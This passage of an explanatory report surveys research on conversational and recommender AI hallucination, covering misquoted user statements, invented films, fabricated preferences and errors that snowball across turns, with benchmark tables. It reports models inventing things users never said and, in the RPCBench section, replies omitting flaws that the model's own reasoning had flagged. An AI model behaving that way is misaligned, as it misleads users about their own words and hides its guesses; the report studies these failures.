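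In a second conversation, the speakers said that an Avengers film was the first film shot in digital IMAX, and later mentioned that *The Lion King* had been dubbed into Zulu. The model named *The Lion King* as the first film shot in digital IMAX and added that it came out in 1994. The date is correct, but nobody had mentioned it, so the model had combined an error about the conversation with a fact from its parametric knowledge.

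The third example contains both of the errors this report is about. The user had said that Oklahoma's state rock song was "Do You Realize??" by the Flaming Lips. When asked to repeat this, the model misstated the song as "Oklahoma!" and invented a history for it, crediting it to Jimmy Rogers and saying that the state had adopted it in 1971.

A model judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 on whether they contained the right information. The table compares four open voice models with chat versions of the text models they are built on.

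| Voice model | Recall of the user's words | Recall of the model's words | Text model: user's words | Text model: model's words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Voice | 1.94 | 2.76 | 4.30 | 3.90 |
| Lyra | 2.51 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| Freeze-Omni | 1.73 | 2.28 | 4.26 | 3.81 |
| MiniCPM-o | 2.44 | 2.84 | 4.28 | 3.84 |

All four voice models recalled the user's words less well than the words labelled as their own, while three of the four text models recalled the user's words better. Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to how a voice model stores the conversation, with both text and sound for its own turns but only sound for the user's. Speaking the answer aloud also caused some of the loss. MiniCPM-o writes a text version of each reply as it speaks, and that version scored 3.22 for the user's words and 3.93 for its own.

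Models also scored badly when they answered "I don't remember that", which is an honest abstention rather than a misstatement, and the study doesn't count how often each kind of failure occurred. The models are from 2024, when some commercial systems were already better. For example, Google had shown Gemini 2.0 recalling a door code from earlier in a conversation.

One part of the study is still relevant to assistants that search old messages. When the researchers gave Lyra the right earlier remark along with the question, its overall score rose from 2.83 to 3.44. An unrelated remark cut the score to 1.96, so a search that fetches the wrong remark can cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. In practice a search tool has to choose the remark, and the tool in the study ranked the right one first only 58% of the time. When Lyra was given the tool's top result, it scored 2.83, the same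 as without a remark.

### Why users miss these errors and struggle to correct them

People can quickly correct ordinary misunderstandings in conversation because a reply shows the speaker how they were understood. If someone asks for a vegetarian restaurant and hears the name of a steakhouse, the mistake is obvious and they can correct it in a few words.

Bensen, drawing on research into how people repair conversations, argues that a misstatement of the record bypasses repair because it presents the model's version as already settled by both sides. The reply in the coding session began, "Got it. That's the right call today". After reading that the model understood, a user will probably move on to the plan. The original message is still on the page, but few people scroll up to compare it with a reply that seems to agree with them.

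A false claim is even easier to miss in a "You mentioned" question, because the question is about something else. A user can say how much repetition they would like without considering whether they had asked for any. To object, they have to ignore the question and dispute its premise, which feels pedantic when the premise looks harmless.

Once a user notices an error, how easily they can show it depends on its type. They can expose a reversal by quoting one sentence from the transcript. An invented statement, like the two-hour limit in the reply about Ana, has no original to quote, and after a hundred messages the user may not be sure that they never said it. If the user misremembered and the model repeats the mistake, neither is likely to correct it.

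Bensen's account is based on theories of human conversation, not on observations of people using chatbots. Finding out how often users catch a misquotation would require an experiment with real people. The simulated user who accepted five false claims in a row was played by a language model, so that result can't replace such an experiment.

A correction leaves the wrong version in the context next to the right one. A summary can be worse, because it may keep only the wrong one. Bensen points out that people often deal with a conversation that has gone wrong by asking for a summary and starting a new chat with it, which can carry over the error without the sentence that would have exposed it.

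## Recommendations, where both errors meet

Someone who asks for a film recommendation wants one that exists and suits them. A reply such as "Try *Arrival*, because it's slow and thoughtful and you said you were tired of action films" makes claims about both the film and the user. A reader can check the claims about the film against a database or a review, but can check the claims about the user only against the conversation.

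A recommendation can be wrong about the film, the user, or both. The reply about Ana was wrong about both, so correcting only the title would have given the siblings a real film chosen for a taste Ana doesn't have, and correcting only the tastes would have given them a well-chosen film that doesn't exist. Other requests depend on only one kind of information. Answering who directed *Arrival* requires only facts about the film, and repeating what the user said requires only the conversation.

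### Items outside the catalogue

A shop or streaming service has a fixed list of what it offers, so invented items are fairly easy to count. In *Beyond Utility*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested language models as recommenders on four collections: beauty products and sports goods from Amazon, films from MovieLens, and musicians from LastFM. The model received a user's history and 20 candidates, and had to pick the best ones. One candidate was the item the user went on to choose, and the other 19 were random.

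Their measure of invention is the average share of recommended items that are not in the catalogue. With *N* users, *K* recommendations for each, a list *R*<sub>u</sub> for user *u*, and a catalogue *I*, it is

*H* = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>u</sub> (1/*K*) Σ<sub>i</sub> **1**(*i* ∉ *I*)

The inner sum runs over the items *i* in *R*<sub>u</sub>, and **1** equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. The paper prints the condition as *i* ∈ *I*, which would count the items inside the catalogue. This must be a mistake, because the paper defines the measure as the proportion of fabricated items and treats lower values as better. For a list of five with one invented title, the corrected formula gives 0.2 and the printed one gives 0.8.

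| Model | Beauty | Sports | Films | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 22.9% | 12.0% | 20.2% | 4.1% |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 3.4% | 4.6% | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.6% | 6.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% |

All these models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest. The rates also count errors in copying, since the candidates' titles were in the prompt and the model only had to reproduce them. According to Jiang and colleagues, the common mistakes were leaving out part of a title, merging several titles, and getting a detail such as a product's capacity wrong. These are closer to misstatements of the context than to inventions like *The Quiet Orbit*, which a model produces when it names films from memory.

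The measure also counts anything missing from the catalogue as made up. The MovieLens collection in the study stops at 2000, so a model that recommended *Arrival*, from 2016, would have scored the same as one that invented a film. That is reasonable for a shop, which can't sell what it doesn't stock, but too strict for a chatbot that only suggests something to watch.

### What restricting the output repairs

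One way to keep a recommender within its catalogue is to let the model write freely and then replace any unknown title with the most similar real one. On the film data, this raised the share of users whose next film appeared in the top five from 62.0% to 67.7% for Claude 3 Haiku, and from 32.7% to 40.1% for Mistral, so some of the apparently invented titles must have been garbled versions of the correct one. GPT-4o, which rarely named films outside the catalogue, gained only 0.1 points.

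Training helps too. After Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.1 8B on recommendation data, the share of its film recommendations that were not in the catalogue fell from 42.5% to 0.1%. For beauty products, the share fell only from 13.9% to 6.4%.

A stricter method checks each token as the model writes a title and blocks any that wouldn't continue a title in the catalogue. This brings the out-of-catalogue rate to zero, but it doesn't give the model any more knowledge. In the reply about Ana, the words "The Quiet" might then lead to *The Quiet Earth*, a 1985 film by Geoff Murphy, which the reply would credit to Denis Villeneuve. This error may be harder to spot than an invented title, since a user who looks up the film will find it. Neural Path Hunter's repairs had a similar weakness when they replaced a wrong name with a real one that didn't fit.

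The developer can fix that as well by filling in the director, running time and price from the database instead of letting the model write them. No catalogue can be used to check what the model says about the user, so these measures would not remove Ana's supposed love of horror or the two-hour limit.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that when a model rarely invents titles, replacing the invented ones with random catalogue items may be good enough. That is probably true for average accuracy, but it is poor advice for a system that also explains its choices, because the explanation would still describe the removed title.

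### True of the film, wrong for the user

An explanation can describe a film correctly and still give the user a bad reason to watch it. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (Wang, 2026) describes someone who watches warm, funny, comforting films and receives a recommendation for a prison drama. The drama has themes of hope and redemption, so it might be a good choice. But the explanation recommends the film for its realistic depiction of suffering, which is an accurate description of something this person avoids.

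Wang defines this failure formally, alongside the more familiar one. Suppose a system recommends item *i* to user *u*. Let *F*<sub>gen</sub> be the set of features that the explanation mentions, and *F*<sub>item</sub> the features the item really has. The explanation contains a factual hallucination if

some *f* in *F*<sub>gen</sub> is not in *F*<sub>item</sub>.

The paper gives the example of a Nolan film described as "directed by Spielberg". This kind of near miss was also the hardest for FADE's detectors to catch.

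For the user's side, let *F*<sub>hist</sub> be the features this user has liked before, *g*<sub>u</sub>(*f*) the user's underlying liking for a feature *f*, and *τ* a threshold. The explanation is preference-inconsistent if

some *f* in *F*<sub>gen</sub> is not in *F*<sub>hist</sub> and has *g*<sub>u</sub>(*f*) < *τ*.

The second condition allows a recommender to praise something the user has never mentioned, as long as the user would probably like it.

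Nobody can observe *g*<sub>u</sub> directly, so Wang estimates it. Software extracts the features that the user praised in past reviews, turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averages the lists. A new feature passes if its similarity to that average is above 0.4. To test the measure, graduate students compared 450 pairs of explanations and chose the one in each pair that better suited the user. They agreed with the measure in 75% to 84% of cases, depending on the type of product. That is good enough to rank systems, but the absolute rates depend heavily on the threshold.

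Only some preference-inconsistent explanations misstate the context. "You'll like it because you enjoy realistic suffering" makes a false claim about the user, while "it shows suffering realistically" makes no claim about them, but the definition covers both. One of the paper's samples does contain a claim about the user. A reader of *Little Women* and *Anne of Green Gables* gets a recommendation for the novel *Eleanor Oliphant Is Completely Fine*, and the explanation from a system called G-Refer is that this reader enjoys "contemporary stories about young women facing challenges at work". Both books in the history are classics, and neither is about office life. Another system, LLM2ER, misdescribed the novel itself as a fast-paced office drama.

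The table gives the average share of an explanation's features that were false or didn't suit the user. All four systems used Llama 3.1 8B.

| System | Books: false | Books: unsuited | Yelp businesses: false | Yelp businesses: unsuited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KG-Flat | 44.5% | 58.1% | 55.1% | 68.2% |
| LLM2ER | 35.2% | 49.8% | 46.3% | 59.1% |
| G-Refer | 11.2% | 45.5% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| PURE | 9.8% | 16.8% | 7.3% | 12.1% |

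Facts about an item can keep an explanation accurate without making it relevant to the user. G-Refer, which looks up facts in a knowledge graph before it writes an explanation, made far fewer false statements about items than LLM2ER, but the reasons it gave suited users hardly any better. The two systems differ in other ways, so Wang's experiments with a single system, PURE, are better evidence. PURE selects facts partly by how well they match the user's history. When it was limited to facts directly attached to the item, false features of Yelp businesses fell slightly, from 7.3% to 6.8%, while features unsuited to the user more than tripled, to 39.5%.

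### Preferences ignored and preferences made up

*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models act on preferences that a user mentioned earlier in a chat. Its benchmark, PrefEval, pairs 1,000 preferences with later questions and presents each preference in three ways, for a total of 3,000 pairs. The user states the preference outright, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it in passing during a conversation about something else.

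An ordinary answer to each question would probably go against the user's stated preference. For example, a user says they dislike jazz and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. Between the preference and the question, the researchers inserted up to about 100,000 tokens of unrelated exchanges from real chats.

A model judge, Claude 3 Sonnet, then checked whether each reply went against the preference, acknowledged a preference, made one up, and was helpful. These four yes-or-no answers determine the type of error.

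| Error type | Goes against the preference | Acknowledges a preference | Makes one up | Helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the preference | Yes | No | Not applicable | Yes |
| Fabricated preference | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inconsistent | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Unhelpful | No | Either | Not applicable | No |

If a user who dislikes jazz asks for recommendations in New Orleans, an unaware model would recommend a jazz club without comment. A model that fabricates might add that the club is ideal for someone who loves live brass bands. An inconsistent model would acknowledge the dislike and recommend the club anyway, and an unhelpful one might reply that it doesn't know what the user likes. The researchers checked 200 of the judge's evaluations by hand and found errors in 5%.

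Of these four failures, only fabrication necessarily involves a false statement about the user. Recommending a jazz club to someone who hates jazz is bad advice, but it isn't a hallucination. Neither is recommending *The Shining* after correctly noting that Ana can't stand horror. A low PrefEval score therefore doesn't by itself mean a high hallucination rate.

The scoring also misses some hallucinations. A fabricated preference counts as an error only if the reply goes against the real one as well, so a model could wrongly claim that the user hates crowds, suggest a quiet boat trip, and pass. None of the four checks covers whether the recommended place exists, so a reply recommending an invented restaurant that fits the user's diet would get full marks.

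Without extra prompting, six models from Anthropic, Meta and Mistral followed the user's preference in only 10% to 17% of cases on average, even though the user had stated it outright ten turns earlier. The most effective prompt was a reminder to consider the earlier discussion and "provide an answer that is consistent with my preference". It raised Claude 3 Sonnet's average from 13% to 99%, but Llama 3 70B's only from 12% to 46%.

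The researchers tried some stronger models on restaurant questions only. The table shows how often they followed the preference.

| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |

The reminder doesn't repeat the preference, so a model that improves after reading it must still be able to find the preference in the conversation. After 300 turns, or about 103,000 tokens, the reminder still worked almost every time for o1-preview, which reasons before it answers. It helped GPT-4o much less than before and didn't help the other two models at all.

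Zhao and colleagues found that without these prompts, most errors came from models that seemed unaware of any preference. The prompts reduced those errors but led models to make up preferences, probably because a request to respect "my preference" presupposes that the user has given one. A model that can't find the preference has to say so or supply something plausible. Claude 3 Sonnet often refused to answer for lack of context, which counted as unhelpful. The "You mentioned" questions in the study of preference elicitation are similar, in that the model sounds attentive but refers to something the user hasn't said.

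Asking a model to criticise and revise its own answer also caused problems. In a multiple-choice version of the test, models that failed to find the preference tended to hallucinate one while revising, then switch to another option at random. Searching the conversation and showing the model the most relevant exchanges worked better for most models, and reduced the share of fabricated preferences for one of the two models whose errors the researchers analysed.

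### Newer models and changing tastes

The models tested in PrefEval date from about 2024. Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) report in *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* that the small open model Qwen3.5-9B scored 44.7% on average across the benchmark's three forms of preference. This isn't directly comparable with the figures above, but it suggests that even small models no longer fail almost every time.

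The same study raised the score to 75.4% without using any correct answers in training. The model produced several answers to a question and, for each pair, described what evidence in the conversation would favour one over the other. A frozen copy of the model checked whether the conversation contained that evidence, and the best-supported answer earned the reward. Rewarding the answer that agreed best with the model's other attempts instead lowered the score to 41.4%, which makes sense because a model can consistently guess the same wrong preference.

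Stronger models still have trouble with long histories. Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, wrote 1,300 preferences for 100 imaginary users and spread the evidence for most of these preferences through chats of up to about 247,000 tokens. They tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and performance dropped significantly as the history grew longer and the user's hints became less direct. They also warn that multiple-choice tests overstate how well models do. If a user dislikes something and three of four options involve it, a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user.

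*HorizonBench* (2026) also tests models on users whose preferences may have changed over time, using 4,245 multiple-choice questions. The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 52.8% right, compared with 20% for random guessing. Every model did worse when the preference had changed. Wrong answers also tended to match the user's old preference, which made up 31.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's errors, compared with 25% if it had picked randomly among the four wrong options. The questions are harder than everyday ones because the benchmark includes only those that five models got wrong without seeing the history.

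A misstatement based on an outdated preference is easy to miss. If a user says they prefer window seats and later changes their mind, "You prefer window seats" is false even though an earlier message supports it. A checker that only searches for a supporting sentence will find that message and miss the later change.

Current models can also apply a preference when something else matters more. *PairPref* (2026) gives a model the same preference in two situations, one where it should guide the answer and one where it shouldn't. When eight models wrote their own replies, they applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that the benchmark kept for analysis. In one case, a user who likes pour-over coffee has a wristband with only enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the sensible reply from a list, but when it wrote its own, it began "Skip the urn"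 and advised postponing coffee until the user could visit another shop.

None of that advice is false, but its fault is almost the opposite of the one in PrefEval, where models failed to use what they had read. A test that rewards a model only for following preferences can't detect this newer fault, and training on such a test might well make it worse.

### When the request itself is wrong

Users can also cause trouble by making requests that rest on a mistake. In *RPCBench*, Chen, Wu and Chang (2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 requests that each contained one deliberate flaw. The requests were for films, news, local businesses, sports goods and books, and each came with a short record of the user's history and the available items.

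In one example, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the catalogue doesn't list type sizes. A model that recommends a book and gives its type size has invented a fact about the item. In another, the record shows that a reader likes dark fantasy and long books, and the reader asks the model to choose between two novels based on the reader's format preferences. The record contains no preference for hardbacks, paperbacks or ebooks, so to answer as asked, the model has to invent a fact about the user.

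On average, the models detected the flaw in 51.5% of cases. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored between 58% and 60%. On 400 sound versions of the requests, the 11 models raised a false alarm only 0.55% of the time, so they weren't flagging requests indiscriminately.

The type of flaw made a large difference:

| What is wrong with the request | Share noticed |
|---|---|
| Information needed for a single choice is missing | 10.0% |
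| The request contradicts itself or the record | 62.9% |
| It depends on facts the record doesn't contain | 76.8% |
| It asks for something the system can't or shouldn't do | 67.2% |

The question about book formats belongs to the first group. Models were much better at detecting that a catalogue lacks type sizes than at detecting that they had too little information to choose. This may be partly because a recommender should normally suggest something even when the instructions are vague, since requests for clarification before every suggestion would be tiresome.

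It isn't always clear that the user is wrong, either. In one request, the user claims never to have been interested in politics and to have avoided articles about Michael Bloomberg, although their reading record includes several. The record is good evidence of what someone using the account opened, but weaker evidence of what interests the user, and on that point a sensible assistant would usually take the user's word. It would be better to mention the articles politely and ask about them than to silently trust either the user or the record.

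Chen and colleagues compared the written reasoning of seven models with their final replies. When the reasoning identified a flaw, the reply left it out 27% of the time. This rose to 73% when the flaw was missing information. By their counts, the reasoning flagged the gap in about 41% of requests with missing information, but the reply mentioned it in only about 11%. A user who sees only the reply can't tell a preference the model found from one its reasoning had identified as a guess.

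### How often two errors share a reply

The best available count of errors that occur together comes from Meituan, a Chinese food delivery and local services company. In *RecRM-Bench*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) labelled 9,391 real replies from Meituan's recommendation assistant for two types of error. An item hallucination is a made-up shop or product, or a detail that conflicts with the shop's real information. A content hallucination is a false or unfounded claim in the more general text, such as misleading background knowledge or a baseless suggestion.

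They found item errors in 3,066 replies, content errors in 1,188, and neither in 6,165. The other 3,226 replies had at least one type of error. The two error counts add up to 4,254, which is 1,028 more than 3,226, so 1,028 replies must have had both, though they don't state this figure.

| | Content error | No content error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item error | 1,028 | 2,038 | 3,066 |
| No item error | 160 | 6,165 | 6,325 |
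| Total | 1,188 | 8,203 | 9,391 |

If the two types of error occurred independently, about 388 replies (3,066 × 1,188 / 9,391) would be expected to contain both. The actual number is more than two and a half times as high. Of the replies with an item error, 34% also had a content error, compared with 2.5% of the replies without one. In GPT-2's film conversations, the two types also occurred together more often than expected by chance, though the difference was smaller.

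As with GPT-2, this doesn't show that one error causes the other. Long replies, difficult requests or the labelling itself could each produce such an overlap. A language model assigned the labels, following instructions that the researchers had developed from 2,000 hand-labelled examples. The model had to check a reply's opening summary against every item and also check the general text for errors, so one false sentence in the summary might count under both headings. It also had to leave out minor errors. Zeng and colleagues report how well automatic labels matched human ones for two other parts of their benchmark, but not for this one.

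More importantly, both categories cover claims about items and the world, but not misstatements of what the user said. The judge received the search results, the reply, a list of items to check, the user's location and the time, but not the user's request. A reply that began "since you asked for somewhere cheap" would therefore have passed even if the user had asked for somewhere quiet. The benchmark also scores how well items match requests, but on a separate sample, so nobody can combine the two sets of labels.

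Chen and colleagues came close to a joint count by judging whether each reply distorted the record it had received or went beyond it, for instance by making up facts. On their flawed requests, GPT-5.5 distorted the record in 16.4% of replies and went beyond it in 3.9%. But each reply got a single label, so a reply that did both was counted only once. The record also mixes facts about the user with facts about the items, and true outside knowledge counts as going beyond it. The latter may be why films had the highest rate, 20.0% across the 11 models. The film records contained little more than titles, genres and years, and most models can supply far more than that about well-known films.

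Wang measured false features and unsuited features in the same explanations, but published only the average for each. If the two averages add up to more than 100%, some features must have both errors. On Yelp, 55.1% of the features in KG-Flat's explanations were false and 68.2% didn't suit the user, for a total of 123.3%. So on average, at least 23.3% of the features in an explanation were both untrue of the business and a poor reason for that customer to go there. Independent errors would overlap in about 38% of features, so this minimum can't show whether the two errors tend to occur together, as they did at Meituan. The other systems' averages are too low to guarantee any substantial overlap.

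None of these studies counts how many replies both invent an item and misstate what the user said. Counting them would require checking every reply in one set of conversations against both a catalogue and the transcript. The transcript check is more laborious, because ruling out an invented request like the two-hour limit means reading the whole conversation.

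## How one error leads to another over several turns

The Meituan counts cover errors within a single reply. An error can also affect later replies, because earlier replies stay in the context.

Suppose the user who was recommended *The Quiet Orbit* asks, "Sounds great, who's in it?" The context now contains the film's title, its supposed director and a user who seems to believe the film exists. The most likely continuation is a list of actors, and any list will be wrong. After a few more questions, the model may also have invented a plot and named a streaming service. These details may fit together well because the model writes each one to agree with those before it.

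Error carry-over, which some researchers call snowballing, means that an earlier error makes a later one more likely. It can happen even when the model keeps track of the conversation. In the film example, the invented title persists because the model follows the conversation closely.

### Why carry-over is hard to measure

The effect of earlier errors on later ones can be slow to appear in average error rates. Suppose a model errs in 10% of replies when the conversation so far has no errors, and in 30% once it has at least one.

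- Turn 1: every conversation is clean, so the error rate is 10%.
- Turn 2: 90% of conversations are still clean, so the rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30% = 12%.
- Turn 3: 81% are still clean, so the rate is 0.81 × 10% + 0.19 × 30% = 13.8%.

In this example, an earlier error triples the risk of another, from 10% to 30%. The average error rate at turn *t* is 30% − 20% × 0.9<sup>*t*−1</sup>, which reaches about 22% by the tenth turn. It rises by less than four points over the first three turns, so a short test could easily miss the increase.

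Errors can also cluster when one error does not cause the next. Suppose a fifth of conversations are about hard topics, where the model is wrong 30% of the time at every turn, and the rest are about easy topics, where it is wrong 5% of the time. The overall error rate is 10% at every turn. Yet a reply that follows an error is wrong 20% of the time, compared with 9% for a reply that follows a correct one, because a conversation with an error in it is more likely to be about a hard topic.

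A rising error rate doesn't prove that earlier errors cause later ones, since later questions may just be harder. A tendency for errors to follow one another doesn't prove it either. As with GPT-2's "history-corrupted" errors, a proper test has to keep the question the same and change only the history.

### Three turns with citations

HalluHard, the benchmark by Fan and colleagues that requires a source for each claim, has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two replies, a second language model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns.

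For the first three subjects, a model judge splits the replies into individual claims, searches the web up to five times for each claim and reads the full text of sources, including PDFs. It then checks that the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In a sample of more than 120 claims, the judge's verdicts matched those of two human annotators on 97% of references and 88% of content. For programming, the judge marks the whole reply as faulty if it contains any invented package, import or function call.

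The table gives the hallucination rates of the two strongest models, averaged over the three turns. Both models date from late 2025.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| The same, with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
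| The same, with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Web search helped both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 a great deal with research and medicine. It didn't help GPT-5.2 with law, and Claude Opus 4.5 did slightly worse at programming when it used search.

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates generally rose from the first turn to the third. Fan and colleagues think the models had started to condition on their own mistakes, and they cite a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues that warned of this "self-conditioning effect". As evidence, Fan's team counted how many of the wrong references in a model's first reply to a research question reappeared later in the conversation.

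| Model | Wrong references in the first reply | Repeated later | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 152 | 19 | 12.5% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 223 | 21 | 9.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7% |

These counts are weak evidence for carry-over. A model that gets a paper's title wrong might make the same mistake in a new conversation, so some of the repeats could have happened without the first reply. On the other hand, the counts leave out any new errors that build on a wrong reference, such as an invented finding attributed to an invented paper.

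A model generates the follow-up questions from a conversation that includes the faulty reply, so a question may refer to a court case that doesn't exist, as a real user's might. The error then reaches the next reply through both the question and the history. This makes the test realistic, but it also means the question and the history change together.

Programming showed the opposite trend, with fewer hallucinations in later turns. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which leaves less room for invention. A narrower request probably also gets a shorter reply, with fewer function calls that could be wrong. In the other subjects, the follow-up questions may well have become harder, which could explain part of the rise in hallucinations. For example, a second question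 about a research paper is likely to ask for details that appear only in its full text, and models were especially bad at those.

### The same question with a different history

*KnowMT-Bench* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) came much closer to isolating the effect of the conversation history. It used 801 questions on medicine, finance and law, each with a reference answer that people had checked and split into separate facts. A model answered each question on its own, and then again as the last question of a conversation with two to five turns. The earlier questions led naturally to the last one, and the model wrote its own answers to them.

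They scored the final answer in two ways. For the factual score, let *p* be the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports, and *r* the share of the reference's facts that the answer covers. The score is the average over all questions of

2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The hallucination score uses the same formula but counts contradictions instead of support. It therefore doesn't count anything that the reference neither supports nor contradicts as a hallucination. Adding inventions that the reference doesn't mention would even lower the score of an answer with one contradiction. This is why the scores look very low next to HalluHard's rates, and they don't measure how much a model made up.

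Most of the models did worse in conversation, though the differences were often small. For the small open model Qwen-2.5-7B, the factual score fell from 19.9% to 17.7% and the hallucination score rose from 3.5% to 3.8%. It also used more tokens per correct fact, up from 367 to 544. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without a conversation. Models trained to reason before answering had no consistent advantage.

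Chen and colleagues then tested whether length or errors were to blame. When they gave Qwen-2.5-7B more history, its answers became wordier, but its hallucination score showed no clear pattern. Next they took 100 of the finance questions and replaced the model's earlier answers with correct ones that people had written using search engines. With this corrected history, the model gave better final answers than it did with its own history or with no history.

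A correct answer to a related question can contain facts that help answer the last one, which makes the second comparison less surprising. The result still shows that conversation is not harmful in itself.

In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues took 85 questions that GPT-4o answered well on its own, with no contradictions, and changed only the turn before each question. That turn contained correct but unrelated information, false and unrelated information, or false information on the same topic. The factual score fell and the hallucination score rose at each step in that order, and false information on the same topic had by far the worst effect.

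Some decline was inevitable because the researchers selected only questions with a perfect hallucination score, which a second attempt could only match or fall below. That selection can't explain why the three versions differed, though, since all of them used the same 85 questions. The differences are good evidence that a false statement in the history can cause errors in a later answer. Because the researchers planted the false statements, a model's own mistakes may have a larger or smaller effect.

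The link was weaker in histories that models had written themselves. The quality of the earlier answers correlated with the quality of the final one at 0.36 for the factual score and 0.25 for the hallucination score. Differences in earlier answers would account for only about 13% and 6% of the variation in the final ones, and some of that could be due to hard topics.

### When the user supplies the falsehood

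A model can also pick up a false statement from its user. University of Arizona News' *Study* describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports*, that exposed seven models to repeated false statements and increasingly argumentative messages over long conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm the false statements and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven models are now old.

All of the models were more likely to accept misinformation about obscure topics. This fits the idea that a model relies more on the context when it has little parametric knowledge of a subject. Users are therefore most likely to mislead a model on subjects where they would have trouble noticing its mistakes.

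DeepSeek-R1 ranked as the easiest model to persuade, but mostly because it tended to give sarcastic answers that the researchers couldn't interpret reliably. Its ranking may therefore reflect how the answers were scored more than how the model behaved.

Errors in the experiment didn't always persist. Four of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, corrected every error when they got a second chance. Some models rejected a false statement at one point in the conversation and accepted it at another. Marvin Slepian, the study's senior author, warns that a doctor who relied on such a model might get either answer by chance. The made-up calculation above is too simple because it assumes that one error raises the risk for the rest of the conversation.

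A model should recover from an error most easily when the evidence is still in the context. In *MM-Snowball*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,992 six-turn conversations about photographs. The first two turns are ordinary questions about the picture. In the third, the user introduces a false detail, for example by calling a cheetah a leopard, and the following questions build on it. In the sixth, the user asks the model to look closely at the image again.

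Accuracy collapsed in turns three to five and recovered considerably in turn six. The models had access to the photograph throughout, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that the growing text of the conversation had made them rely less on it. The request to look again may also have worked as a hint that something was wrong, which a user who believed the leopard was there would have no reason to give.

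Asking the model to reread the conversation could correct the claim about Ana in much the same way, but it wouldn't help with *The Quiet Orbit*, which the model itself introduced.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

An early guess about what the user wants can lead to later errors even if nobody has said anything false. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) tested 15 models on tasks that a simulated user either explained all at once or revealed piece by piece. Performance was 39% lower on average when the task was revealed piece by piece. They conclude that models which take a wrong turn in a conversation "get lost and do not recover".

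They attribute this to models assuming too much too early and then holding on to the assumption. If someone asks for a film for the evening, the model may recommend a violent thriller straight away. When the user adds that a six-year-old will be watching, the model may look for a milder thriller, although the user never asked for a thriller. In that case, the model is treating its own guess as part of the request, much like the two-hour limit in the reply about Ana.

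The 39% drop is in performance on tasks that included writing code and solving mathematics problems. It is not a hallucination rate, because a model can fail at these tasks without making a false statement about the user.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, dispute that the models are at fault. They argue that guessing early is reasonable, because training rewards helpful answers and penalises evasive ones. In their view the trouble is that people express themselves in fragments, and a model tuned to the average user misreads them. For example, it may take a user's next remark as approval of its last answer when the user meant it as a correction. They express the argument as

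*P*(*R* | *C*) = Σ<sub>*I*</sub> *P*(*R* | *I*) × *P*(*I* | *C*)

where *R* is the response, *C* the conversation and *I* what the user might want. The first factor on the right is the model's ability to do a task once the goal is clear, and the second is its ability to infer the goal. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second factor.

To test this, they placed a second model, the mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request, following rules that another model derived from earlier failures. The table shows average scores on tasks involving code, database queries, function calls and mathematics.

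| Model | Request all at once | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

(The paper prints 92.7% for GPT-5.2's first score, but its four task scores average 91.1%.)

Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a memory system that retrieves facts from the conversation, its score rose only from 53.6% to 56.5%. Giving it a summary instead raised the score to 54.7%. The mediator did far better with the same conversation.

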